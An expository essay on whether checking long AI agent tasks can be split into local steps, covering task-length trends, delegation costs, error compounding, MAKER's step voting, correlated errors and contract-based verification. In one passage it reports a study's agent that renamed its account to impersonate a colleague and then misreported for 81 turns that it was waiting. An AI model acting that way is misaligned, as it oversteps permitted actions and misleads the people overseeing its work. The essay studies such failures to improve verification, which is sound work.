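# Whether the checking of long AI tasks can be split into local steps

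## Checking a long task as a whole or in parts

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act, which engineers call the harness. The harness gives the model its context, runs the commands the model writes, keeps track of the state of the work, and schedules checks and retries. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of where agents fail, uses roughly this definition. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can open files, run programs, search the web and message people, using the result of each action to choose the next. It sometimes works this way for hours, and the person who set the task may see only the finished work.

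AI tasks have grown long. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed with a given reliability, so an agent is expected to fail half the time at its 50% horizon. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

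The week is a rough figure. Most of the human times behind it are estimates, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in METR's human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time would barely change. An error of that size would turn five working days into two or eleven. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam puts the tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside AI companies at about nine minutes for Google and sixteen for OpenAI (the second after his own adjustment). Extrapolations from METR's chart at the same success rate are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Part of the reason may be that benchmark tasks are easy to check. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that they are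 well-defined and self-contained, whereas workplace tasks often connect to other tasks, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did them well.

### When delegation pays

In *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the Russian technology site iXBT reported OpenAI's figures on its research staff's current use of AI agents. Agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. They now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. The median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day in October at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. OpenAI warns that the success rates also depend on which tasks people choose to hand over.

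So a researcher at an AI company receives some 45 hours of machine work a day, much of it wrong, and somebody has to find the errors. AI work outside these companies needs checking too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

Suppose a task would take a person *H* hours, an agent gets it right with probability *p*, and checking the result takes *V* hours. If the check finds every failure and the person redoes the failed tasks by hand, the expected human time is *V* + (1 − *p*)*H*. Delegation therefore saves time only if *V* < *pH*. For a six-hour task at OpenAI's 35%, the check has to take less than about two hours and six minutes. This calculation leaves out the cost of running the agent and treats failed runs as worthless, though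 they may be partly useful, so the true limit could be higher or lower.

If tasks get longer while *p* stays the same, whether delegation remains worthwhile depends on how fast checking time grows. Growth is linear if doubling the task's length doubles the checking time, and superlinear if it more than doubles it. Suppose checking the six-hour task takes an hour and a half, which is under the limit. With linear growth, a twelve-hour task needs three hours of checking against a limit of 4.2, and delegation is worthwhile at every length if it is worthwhile at one. If checking time instead grows with the square of the length, the twelve-hour task needs six hours of checking, and the person would do better to do the task themselves. Once checking time exceeds the limit, people either do long tasks themselves or accept the AI's work unchecked. The second outcome seems at least as likely, since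 a deadline is visible and a missed error usually isn't at first.

Careful checking can also show that apparent gains aren't real. METR compared what agents and people spend to get the same improvement in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to have sped up the training, but verification showed that their gains were random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 produced real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

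Machine cost and human attention need to be counted separately. Machine cost is the price of computing for the agent's work and any automated checks on it, and a company can buy more computing. Human attention is the time of people who understand the work well enough to judge it, and a researcher has the same number of hours in a day whether four agents are running or sixteen. Superlinear growth in machine cost may be tolerable for quite a while if each check is cheap, but superlinear growth in the demand for attention exceeds the available hours much sooner.

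### A billing migration in 40 steps

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its billing records from an old system to a new one, and the agent does so in 40 steps. Early on, the agent exports the customer list and builds a table that matches old customer numbers to new ones. Later it converts the invoices, copies payments and credit notes, sets up tax rates and restarts the monthly subscriptions. At the end it switches the old system off.

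A **step** is one piece of such a task, with a defined input and output. For example, converting the invoices is a step that takes old invoice files and produces files in the new format. A **local check** examines one step using only that step, its input and its output. A reviewer (a person or a program) might compare a sample of converted invoices with the originals, without needing to know anything about tax rates or subscriptions.

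For that, the reviewer needs a **specification**, a statement of what a step or a whole system must do. "Every invoice in the old files appears exactly once in the new ones, with the same amount and date" is a specification of the conversion step. For Wang and colleagues, a task specification consists of the outcome to reach, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take, and the budget. The permitted actions are easy to forget, and they matter for a later case.

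An **interface** is everything one step passes to another or relies on in another. It includes the converted files and assumptions that may not be written down, such as that all amounts are in euros or that an earlier step has already removed duplicate customers. A **global property** is a requirement on the whole result that nobody can check from any single part. For example, no customer should pay twice for the same month. Whether this holds depends on how the old invoices and the restarted subscriptions fit together, so a reviewer who sees only one of the two steps cannot check it.

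The number of interfaces in the migration depends on which steps can affect each other. If each of the 40 steps affects only the next one, there are 39 interfaces. If every step can affect every other, there is one interface for each pair of steps, which makes 40 × 39 / 2 = 780. For *n* steps, the counts are *n* − 1 and *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

| Steps | Interfaces if each step touches only the next | Interfaces if every step can affect every other |
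|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 190 |
| 40 | 39 | 780 |
| 80 | 79 | 3,160 |

Doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the number of interfaces in a chain, where each step connects only to the next, and roughly quadruples the number of pairs of steps. Real tasks lie somewhere between. In the 40-step migration, all 37 steps after step 3 might use the table of customer numbers that step 3 builds. Step 4 is already linked to step 3, so this adds 36 interfaces to the chain's 39, for a total of 75, which is still linear in the number of steps. The total grows faster if longer tasks also bring more shared tables, settings and conventions, each used by most of the steps after it. Checking all 780 pairs could still miss faults that need a particular combination of three steps, and 40 steps contain 9,880 such combinations.

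### What the total cost consists of

The cost of checking a long task has five parts:

total cost = local checks + writing specifications + checking combinations + checking the whole + repeating checks after repairs

As an invented example, suppose that each of the billing migration's 40 steps takes ten minutes to check locally and fifteen minutes to specify, that each interface takes five minutes to check, and that a trial billing run at the end takes four hours. The local checks then take 6 hours 40 minutes and the specifications 10 hours. With 39 interfaces, the interface checks take 3 hours 15 minutes, and the total before any repairs is about 24 hours. If every pair of steps has an interface, there are 780 interfaces, which take 65 hours to check, and the total is about 86 hours. With 80 steps and an interface between every pair, the interface checks take more than 260 hours.

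Repairs add to the checking time. If the trial run reveals a mistake in the table from step 3, the reviewer may have to check the 37 later steps again, which would take another 6 hours 10 minutes, almost as long as the first round of local checks.

Reducing the work in one part of checking often adds work in another. More careful specifications take longer to write but may spare the reviewer from checking many of the combinations. Splitting the same migration into 80 smaller steps makes each local check easier but creates more interfaces. Easy local checks are therefore weak evidence that the total work is small.

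A low total of review hours also means little without the rate of missed errors, which is the share of finished tasks in which a serious error gets past every check. A reviewer who approved everything would have the lowest total. A method that takes 24 hours is better than one that takes 86 only if it lets through no more bad migrations, and skipping 741 of the 780 interfaces is a saving only if those interfaces rarely contain a fault. The missed-error rate also matters when comparing tasks of different lengths. If the company accepts one bad migration in a hundred, that limit covers all the steps together, whether there are 40 or 80. A local check that was good enough in the 40-step task may therefore be too lax in the 80-step task, even though the step itself is the same.

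### Does good decomposition keep the cost in proportion?

Those who think checking can be split into local steps argue that a planner can divide the work so that each step needs little from the others, as engineers divide a large program into modules, and can write down what passes between steps. The reviewer then has a limited amount to read for each step, however many steps there are. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a related idea, more about solving problems than checking solutions, in which many contributors work on small pieces without knowing the big picture. On this view, a task with 780 live interfaces is badly planned and should be planned again.

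Some of the evidence on failed runs fits this position. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the first fault that led to the failure. In 40 runs it was a wrong choice by an agent that had adequate information, and in 25 it was a fabrication, such as a lookup result the agent never obtained. A good local check should catch many of these faults, since the evidence against them is often in the step's own input.

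The opposing view is that the hard errors come from how the parts connect. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. No single step was a familiar kind of model error, they write, and "the damage comes from how the steps connect". Across the 95 runs, the error typically spread from where it began, for example from one agent's plan into messages to other agents and then into actions. In 72% of the runs the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly reports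 that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills that single steps require. That finding comes from much weaker models, though, and what holds for doing the work may not carry over to checking it.

The renamed account is a less clear case against local checking than it looks, because both steps would have failed their own checks if there had been any. A specification that listed the permitted actions would have ruled out the renaming, and a local check of the next step would have found a message for Alex Turner in someone else's inbox. But somebody would have had to foresee that an agent might rename an account, and write a rule that excluded it. This moves the work from checking combinations of steps to writing specifications, and it isn't obvious that there is less of it.

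The study cannot show which of the two views is right. A language model did the annotation with no human check of agreement, and all the runs took place in sandboxes, on question answering and programming. More importantly, nobody had systematically checked the individual steps first. How much work checking takes depends on which errors would remain after every step had passed, and a sample of mostly unchecked failures cannot show that.

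In the billing migration, the two sides disagree about whether the 741 pairs of non-adjacent steps need checking. One side holds that a good plan makes it safe to ignore nearly all of them. The other doubts this, and adds that establishing that two steps don't affect each other is itself a kind of checking, which takes work.

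## Errors that accumulate over many steps

Even if a reviewer of the billing migration can ignore the 741 pairs of non-adjacent steps, all 40 steps still have to be right. If each step fails with probability *e*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* steps all succeed is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% per step, a 40-step task succeeds 67% of the time, an 80-step task 45% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

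By the same formula, to get the whole task right nine times out of ten, the company needs *e* to be at most about 0.26% for 40 steps and 0.13% for 80. For a million steps, it needs roughly one error in ten million steps. These limits apply to the errors that remain after checking.

This assumes that every step is equally risky, that failures are independent, and that one failed step ruins the task. How well real agents fit these assumptions is still disputed.

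### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the formula to METR's data on 170 tasks, treating each minute of human work as a step. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each of these minutes, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes day-long tasks half the time would complete two-day tasks a quarter of the time.

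If an AI model fails at a constant rate over the course of a task, its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Its 90% horizon should be about a seventh, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of one quarter, and Ord attributed the difference from one third to noise. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons that are a quarter to a sixth of 50% horizons across models, so 80% horizons are mostly shorter than a constant failure rate predicts.

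Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used the Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall over time. A shape parameter of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower value means a falling one. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37. The difference is large for work that needs high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes at a constant rate, but about two minutes at a shape of 0.6. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer, so Ord calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

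The withdrawal may have been premature. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length is not enough to tell whether the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is higher for some tasks than for others. Nearly all the successes on long tasks then come from tasks with low failure rates, so the overall curve flattens as though agents became less likely to fail as they worked. Ord himself had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

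Zhao gets around the problem by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two runs of an hour-long task both succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds at a similar two-hour task, because both require two hours without failure. In METR's data, both runs succeeded more often than that. Under Zhao's assumptions, this suggests that the failure rate rises as the task goes on. The pattern held for all five of the strongest models in METR's first data release, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 from 2025. In the second release it held for nine of the ten strongest, but for none of them once Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The pattern could also mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. Zhao concludes that only experiments on the same task at several lengths can settle the question.

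*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to such an experiment, with 10,664 runs on four kinds of task at varying lengths. Decay of the form (1 − *e*)ⁿ fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some critical length and then failed, so testing an agent on short versions of a job would give no warning. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model, and decay was steeper on a cipher than on a ledger. The formula is therefore a reasonable first guess, as long as somebody measures *e* on the kind of task in question.

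### Voting on every step

On any of these accounts, the chance of success falls towards zero as steps are added, unless something removes errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that does this after every step. Each call to the language model performs one step and receives only the information that step needs. Several calls attempt the same step, and the system accepts an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of every other answer. Before counting votes, MAKER discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format. It doesn't try to repair them, because a garbled answer often means that the reasoning behind it went wrong too.

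Suppose each call gets a step right with probability *p*, and voting stops when one answer leads by *k* votes. In the worst case, all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the right answer *k* ahead then gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so the swapped sequence is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times as probable. This is true of every such sequence, so the odds of a wrong decision against a right one are also ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ. At 99% accuracy, each extra vote of lead divides the odds by 99, so a lead of two leaves odds of 1 to 9,801 and a lead of four about 1 to 96 million.

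With *s* steps, the expected number of wrong decisions is about *s* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ. The second factor shrinks exponentially in *k*, so *k* only has to grow as the logarithm of *s* to keep the number of expected errors fixed. For a 90% chance that the whole task is right, *k* is ln(*s*/0.105) / ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rounded up to a whole vote. Each call adds 2*p* − 1 votes to the lead on average, so a decision takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) calls. The whole task takes *s* times as many calls, a total that grows as *s* ln *s*.

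At 99% accuracy per call, the formulas give these values:

| Required lead *k* | Longest task with a 90% chance of no error | Calls per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 steps | 1.00 |
| 2 | about 1,030 steps | 2.04 |
| 3 | about 102,000 steps | 3.06 |
| 4 | about 10 million steps | 4.08 |

A task of 1,000 steps needs a lead of two and about 2,040 calls. A task of 1,000,000 steps needs a lead of four and about 4.08 million calls, so a task 1,000 times longer needs about 2,000 times as many calls. Some of that increase comes from rounding the leads up to whole numbers. With the unrounded leads of 1.99 and 3.50, the longer task would need about 1,750 times as many calls. The calls for one step can run in parallel, so the waiting time grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

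The cost stays this low only if each call performs very few steps. If each call performs *m* steps, two calls support the same answer only if they match on all *m*. In Meyerson and colleagues' analysis, a call produces either the right answer or its strongest rival with probability *p*ᵐ⁻¹. The other calls are wasted, so each useful vote takes 1/*p*ᵐ⁻¹ calls on average, which grows exponentially with *m*.

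For a million steps at 99% accuracy, the formulas give a cost per step of 4.1 times the price of a single-step call when each call does one step. With ten steps per call, this falls to 3.4 times, because there are fewer decisions and a lead of three is enough. It rises to 8.3 times with 100 steps per call and about 47,000 times with 1,000. The argument for tiny steps is therefore mainly a reason to avoid very large ones. A planner has some freedom in between, which is useful because every cut between steps creates an interface.

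### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves. Single models had solved the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes 31 or 63 moves, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

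The team first estimated error rates on randomly chosen moves, which stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. It then picked gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, because it was the cheapest of the commercial models once errors were taken into account. By the formula, a 95% chance of a perfect run required a lead of three. Each call received the rules, the previous move and the current arrangement of the disks, and had to return the next move and the resulting arrangement. MAKER discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words). Short answers were wrong about one time in a thousand, compared with roughly one time in ten for answers longer than about 700 tokens.

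The run finished without an error. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, so those three rounds accounted for nearly all of the cost.

Step 10,241 was the worst case and took 18 rounds of voting. In the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for this step, the model mistook the bottom disk of one peg, disk 14, for the top one, and so moved disk 13 onto that peg. The illegal move was the same in both answers, but the resulting arrangement was written differently, so MAKER counted them as two separate candidates. The vote would have been closer if the arrangements had matched.

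Both arrangements also break the puzzle's rules by putting a larger disk on top of a smaller one. A few lines of code could have rejected them without a vote, but MAKER's filter only checked that the answer listed every disk once.

### What made the puzzle easy to split

A person wrote one rule that specified all 1,048,575 steps, and the prompt contained it: move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A billing migration with 40 steps, by contrast, needs a different specification for each step.

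The previous move and three short lists of numbers also contained all the information each call could need. In the migration, steps rely on unwritten assumptions too, and a call that sees only its own input cannot check them.

Meyerson and colleagues tested only execution, which they distinguish from insight, such as finding a plan. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be split this way, or whether finding the split would take too much computing.

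In a smaller experiment, the models did the splitting themselves. The system repeatedly broke a multiplication into two simpler problems, and other model calls voted on the proposed splits and on the answers. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is some evidence that voting can also help with planning, though every multiplication has one exact answer and the tasks were short.

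### When most attempts make the same mistake

Voting measures how often independent attempts agree. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) therefore classes MAKER's voting as redundancy rather than a check of whether an answer is correct. Agreement is good evidence of correctness only when incorrect attempts fail in different ways.

Suppose the old billing system stores amounts in cents, but the export file doesn't give the unit. At the conversion step, 60% of attempts read the amounts as euros, which makes every customer's new invoice a hundred times too large, and 40% get it right. Accepting the first answer to lead by one vote gives the right answer 40% of the time. Requiring a lead of four lowers this to 16%, and a lead of ten to less than 2%. Extra votes help only on steps where the right answer is the most common one. On other steps they make the mistake more likely to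 win, and the final vote looks as convincing as it would for a correct answer.

The average error rate doesn't show whether a model fails at random or always fails on the same steps. One model might have a 1% chance of failing on any step, while another is always right on 99% of steps and always wrong on the other 1%. Both would get the same score on a test with one attempt per step. Voting among several attempts at each step would make the first model almost perfect but wouldn't help the second.

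Running the same steps twice can show whether errors are independent or recur on particular steps. Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 random steps twice, and no step failed both times. But that sample could easily miss 50 consistently bad steps among a million, and one is enough to ruin the run. In the full experiment, the team counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such steps. There were many more when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and strict filtering removed some of them. The run succeeded, so the remaining shared errors never won a vote in this puzzle, but this doesn't show how common they are in other work.

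Shared errors make voting less useful even when they don't win the vote. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that *N* correlated votes are worth: *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, nine votes are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than about 3.3.

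A group of voters can also do well on most steps and badly on a few. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with a hidden condition that sometimes raises the error rate of all nine voters. If each voter's error rate rises to 30%, the majority is wrong only 10% of the time, but at 70% it is wrong 90% of the time.

As a result, errors again compound over long tasks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models a shared cause that sometimes makes all attempts at a step fail together. The error rate per step then never falls below the correlation *ρ* times the error rate of a single attempt. With an error rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.1, this floor is 0.1% per step. A task of 1,000 steps then succeeds at most 37% of the time, however many votes the company pays for.

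Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between attempts or using different models. Both should help with odd slips like the one at step 10,241. Rewording is unlikely to help with the invoices in cents, because every version of the prompt would lack the same information. Different models may not help much either. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that language models often agree on the same wrong answer.

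### Less regular tasks

As of November 2026, nobody seems to have published an attempt to repeat MAKER's voting on a long task with irregular steps. The closest experiment is Anchan and Sen's, which tests the division into small steps without the voting. Their agents reconcile a ledger one transaction at a time, and two of the dependencies reach back over many steps. The researchers measured how much accuracy a single agent lost as its record of the work grew, and how much was lost when an agent passed its work to a fresh one through a written summary. From these they predicted that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would beat a single agent on ledgers of more than about ten transactions. The chain did better at all three lengths they tried (20, 50 and 100 transactions), and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time.

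So dividing the work can help on a task that looks more like bookkeeping than a puzzle, though this is one task and one model. The result also shows a source of failure that MAKER could leave out, which is that each handoff in the ledger loses some information. These losses compound as errors do. For illustration, Anchan and Sen assume a loss of about 2% per handoff. A ledger of 100 transactions has 19 handoffs, so the chance of success would fall to 68% even if every agent did its own part perfectly. Voting cannot recover what a summary left out, because all the voters read the same summary.

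How a task is divided may matter more than how many agents work on it. Anchan and Sen report a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which six automated systems of cooperating agents mostly did worse than asking one model several times, often at more than ten times the cost. On one task with a lot of material to read, a division designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and newer ones may be better at dividing up their own work. If they aren't, an expert has to do it, which takes human attention that voting otherwise hardly uses.

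If errors are independent, the number of calls needed for voting grows as *s* ln *s*, and for tasks the size of the billing migration it grows only in proportion to *s*. At 99% accuracy per step and a 90% target for the whole task, a lead of two is enough for anything between 11 and about 1,030 steps, so going from 40 steps to 80 doubles the number of calls. If a fixed fraction of steps produces shared errors, the number of such steps also grows in proportion to the task, but voting cannot find them. Those steps need a check that relies on something other than agreement, such as a contract that states what the step must deliver. Since a vote can be unanimous on a bad step as well as a good one, that check may have to cover every step.

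## Contracts that join verified parts

A **contract** specifies what one part of a task may assume and what it must deliver. If the contract for the migration's conversion step states that the old amounts are in cents, a reviewer can reject an invoice that is a hundred times too large, no matter how many attempts produced the same amount. For a long task, the question is whether 40 steps that each meet their contract produce a correct migration.

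### Two steps in sequence

In 1969, the computer scientist Tony Hoare published *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which gave a way to join proofs about steps that run one after another. In the notation that grew out of it, {*P*} *S* {*Q*} means that if *P* is true before *S* runs, and *S* finishes, then *Q* is true afterwards. By the sequence rule, if {*P*} *S₁* {*Q*} and {*Q*} *S₂* {*R*}, then {*P*} *S₁*; *S₂* {*R*}, where the semicolon means that *S₂* runs after *S₁*. The rule holds because *S₁* ends with *Q* true, which is all *S₂* needs in order to end with *R* true.

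Suppose the migration builds its table of customer numbers and then immediately converts the invoices. The contracts could use these three conditions:

- *P*: the exported customer list contains every customer who has an invoice.
- *Q*: the table gives each of these customers exactly one new number, and no two customers share a number.
- *R*: every old invoice appears exactly once in the new files, with the same amount and date, under the new number of the same customer.

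One reviewer checks the table against the customer list. Another assumes *Q* and checks the conversion, without asking how the agent built the table. If both checks pass, *R* follows from *P*, and nobody has to look at the two steps together.

The middle condition must be one that the first step guarantees and that is enough for the second. If the table step only guarantees a new number for every *active* customer, the contracts don't join, because closed accounts also have old invoices. A reviewer can find this gap by comparing the two contracts, without running either step. A chain of 40 steps therefore needs 40 local checks and 39 comparisons between what one step delivers and what the next assumes.

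The same idea works for functions in a program. When function A calls function B, a checker can use B's contract and ignore B's code. Suppose a program has ten functions in a chain, and each one except the last calls the next one twice. A checker that follows every call into the code goes through 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 function bodies, but with contracts it checks ten. The total work is then the sum of the work for each function, which depends only on that function's own code and the contracts of the functions it calls.

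*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes BMC-Agent, a tool in which AI agents decide how to apply a formal checker and a conventional program runs it. The tool treats function contracts as obligations, and it found bugs in real device drivers that a checker working on the whole program at once could not reach. Its results are bounded, meaning they cover only runs up to a certain length. When the checker reports a failure that could not happen in practice, the tool refines the contract and passes the change on through the functions that call each other, so one bad contract can require more than one check.

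### What a step leaves alone

The condition *Q* above is incomplete. The conversion step also needs the old invoice files to be intact, so *Q* must include this condition, and the table step's contract must guarantee it, although building the table has nothing to do with invoices. If each of the 40 steps produced one file that the last step needs, the second step's contract would have to guarantee that one earlier file is intact, the third step's contract would have to cover two, and so on, for a total of 780 guarantees, one for each pair of steps. Contracts written this way would bring back the quadratic growth they were meant to avoid.

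Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000 for programs that alter shared memory, removes the need for these promises. It writes *P* ∗ *F* for "*P* and *F* are both true, and they concern separate parts of memory". Its frame rule allows a reviewer who has established {*P*} *S* {*Q*} to conclude {*P* ∗ *F*} *S* {*Q* ∗ *F*} for any *F*. This is valid because a program that reaches outside the memory *P* describes doesn't satisfy the contract. The table step's contract therefore mentions only the customer list and the table. The invoice files go into *F*, and the frame rule guarantees that they are unchanged.

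A contract of this kind lists what a step may touch, and that list is much shorter than a list of what it must not touch. A contract that only let the step read a directory and send one message would have prevented the agent from renaming its chat account, even if nobody had foreseen that it might.

For an agent, though, the steps must be separate in the real systems they act on. Two names can refer to the same stored data, as when the "customers" and "contacts" tables are two views of one table. Two steps that write to different files may still share a daily limit on requests to the bank. File permissions can enforce much of the separation, but someone has to notice the shared limit and write it into the contracts.

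### Parts that run at the same time

The sequence rule assumes that nothing else happens between the end of one step and the start of the next. If several agents work on the migration in parallel, one may change the table while another is reading it.

Model checking is the standard automated method here. A model checker goes through the reachable states of a finite model of a system and tests the requirement in each one. Ten processes with ten states each have 100 states counted separately but 10¹⁰ joint states, because each process can be in any of its states whatever the others are doing. Each additional process adds ten to the separate count and multiplies the joint count by ten, a growth researchers call the state explosion. At a million states a second, checking the joint states of ten processes would take nearly three hours, and checking those of twenty would take about three million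 years. These joint counts and times are upper limits, because real systems can't reach all of their joint states.

Checking the 100 states separately isn't enough, because what one process does depends on the others. Assume-guarantee reasoning replaces the others with an assumption about them. Let *M₁* and *M₂* be parts that run together, *P* the requirement on the pair, and *A* an assumption about *M₂*. The simplest rule is:

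1. If *M₁* satisfies *P* in any surroundings that satisfy *A*,
2. and *M₂* satisfies *A* in any surroundings,
3. then *M₁* and *M₂* together satisfy *P*.

Suppose *M₁* and *M₂* have 1,000 states each and *A* has five. Together, *M₁* and *M₂* have up to a million joint states, while the two separate checks cover up to 5,000 each, a reduction that comes entirely from *A* being small.

*Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) uses the example of a communication channel with two parts. Input takes an item, sends it to Output, and waits for an acknowledgement before taking the next one. Output passes the item out of the channel, then acknowledges it. In the migration, Input could be an agent that reads old invoices and Output one that writes new ones. Items must enter and leave the channel alternately, starting with one entering.

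Input cannot guarantee this alone, because it would take a second item too early if something acknowledged the first without putting it out. The assumption is therefore that Output puts out an item only after receiving it, and acknowledges it only after putting it out. Input meets the requirement in any surroundings that behave this way, and a separate check shows that Output does. By the rule, the channel is correct, although nobody has checked the two parts together.

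### Circular assumptions

In the channel, Input relies on Output, but the proof about Output doesn't rely on Input. Often, though, each part relies on the other, and then the proof can go wrong.

Suppose the invoice agent promises to deliver its file if the payment agent delivers one, and the payment agent promises to deliver its file if the invoice agent does. Both agents keep their promises even if each waits forever for the other, so the promises do not guarantee that the files will arrive.

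Suppose each agent promises to write no duplicate record as long as the other has written none. If there are no duplicates at the start, there will never be any, because whichever agent wrote the first one would have broken its promise while the other was still keeping its own. *Open Systems in TLA*, by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, defines contracts in this form, in which a system must satisfy its guarantee only as long as its environment satisfies the assumption. If each agent instead promised only to write no duplicate at a moment when the other writes none, both could write one at the same instant without breaking their promises.

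Circular reasoning can be sound for requirements that something bad never happens, provided the promises cover one more moment than the assumptions. For requirements that something good eventually happens, one agent has to act first without relying on the other. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010) calls the mutual dependence a known source of unsoundness, but gives a circular rule that is sound and can prove every true property of the kind it covers. It also shows how to convert between circular and non-circular proofs, which suggests that circular reasoning adds more convenience than proving power.

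Even experts make mistakes when they reason about combining specifications. Lamport writes that while he and Abadi were working on *Composing Specifications* (1993), they convinced themselves of incorrect results several times, and found the errors only when they tried to write structured proofs. A planner who writes 40 contracts for a migration in an afternoon is unlikely to be more careful than they were.

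### Finding the assumptions

The rule doesn't supply *A*. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) tried assume-guarantee reasoning on large verification problems and found that success depended on building suitable abstraction modules, which are simplified stand-ins for parts of the system. Each stand-in had to be justified, which could require further stand-ins, so they had to repeat the process.

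Păsăreanu and colleagues automated the search with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown pattern from yes-or-no questions. It works roughly as follows:

1. L* picks short sequences of actions at the interface and asks, for each, whether *M₁* would still meet the requirement if its surroundings behaved that way. A model checker answers.
2. From the answers, L* proposes an assumption, and the model checker tests it against both conditions of the rule.
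3. If a test fails, the checker returns the sequence of actions that caused the failure. Either the sequence is a real fault in the system, or L* uses it to correct the assumption and tries again.

For the channel, the first proposal allowed Output to acknowledge items but not to put any out. The checker found that Input could then take a second item too early. The second proposal was the assumption described above, and it passed both tests.

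They then replaced Output with a version that can accept several items before putting one out. The channel was still correct, because Input never sends two items in a row, but the second proposal now failed. After two more rounds, L* reached the weakest assumption, which allows everything Input can tolerate.

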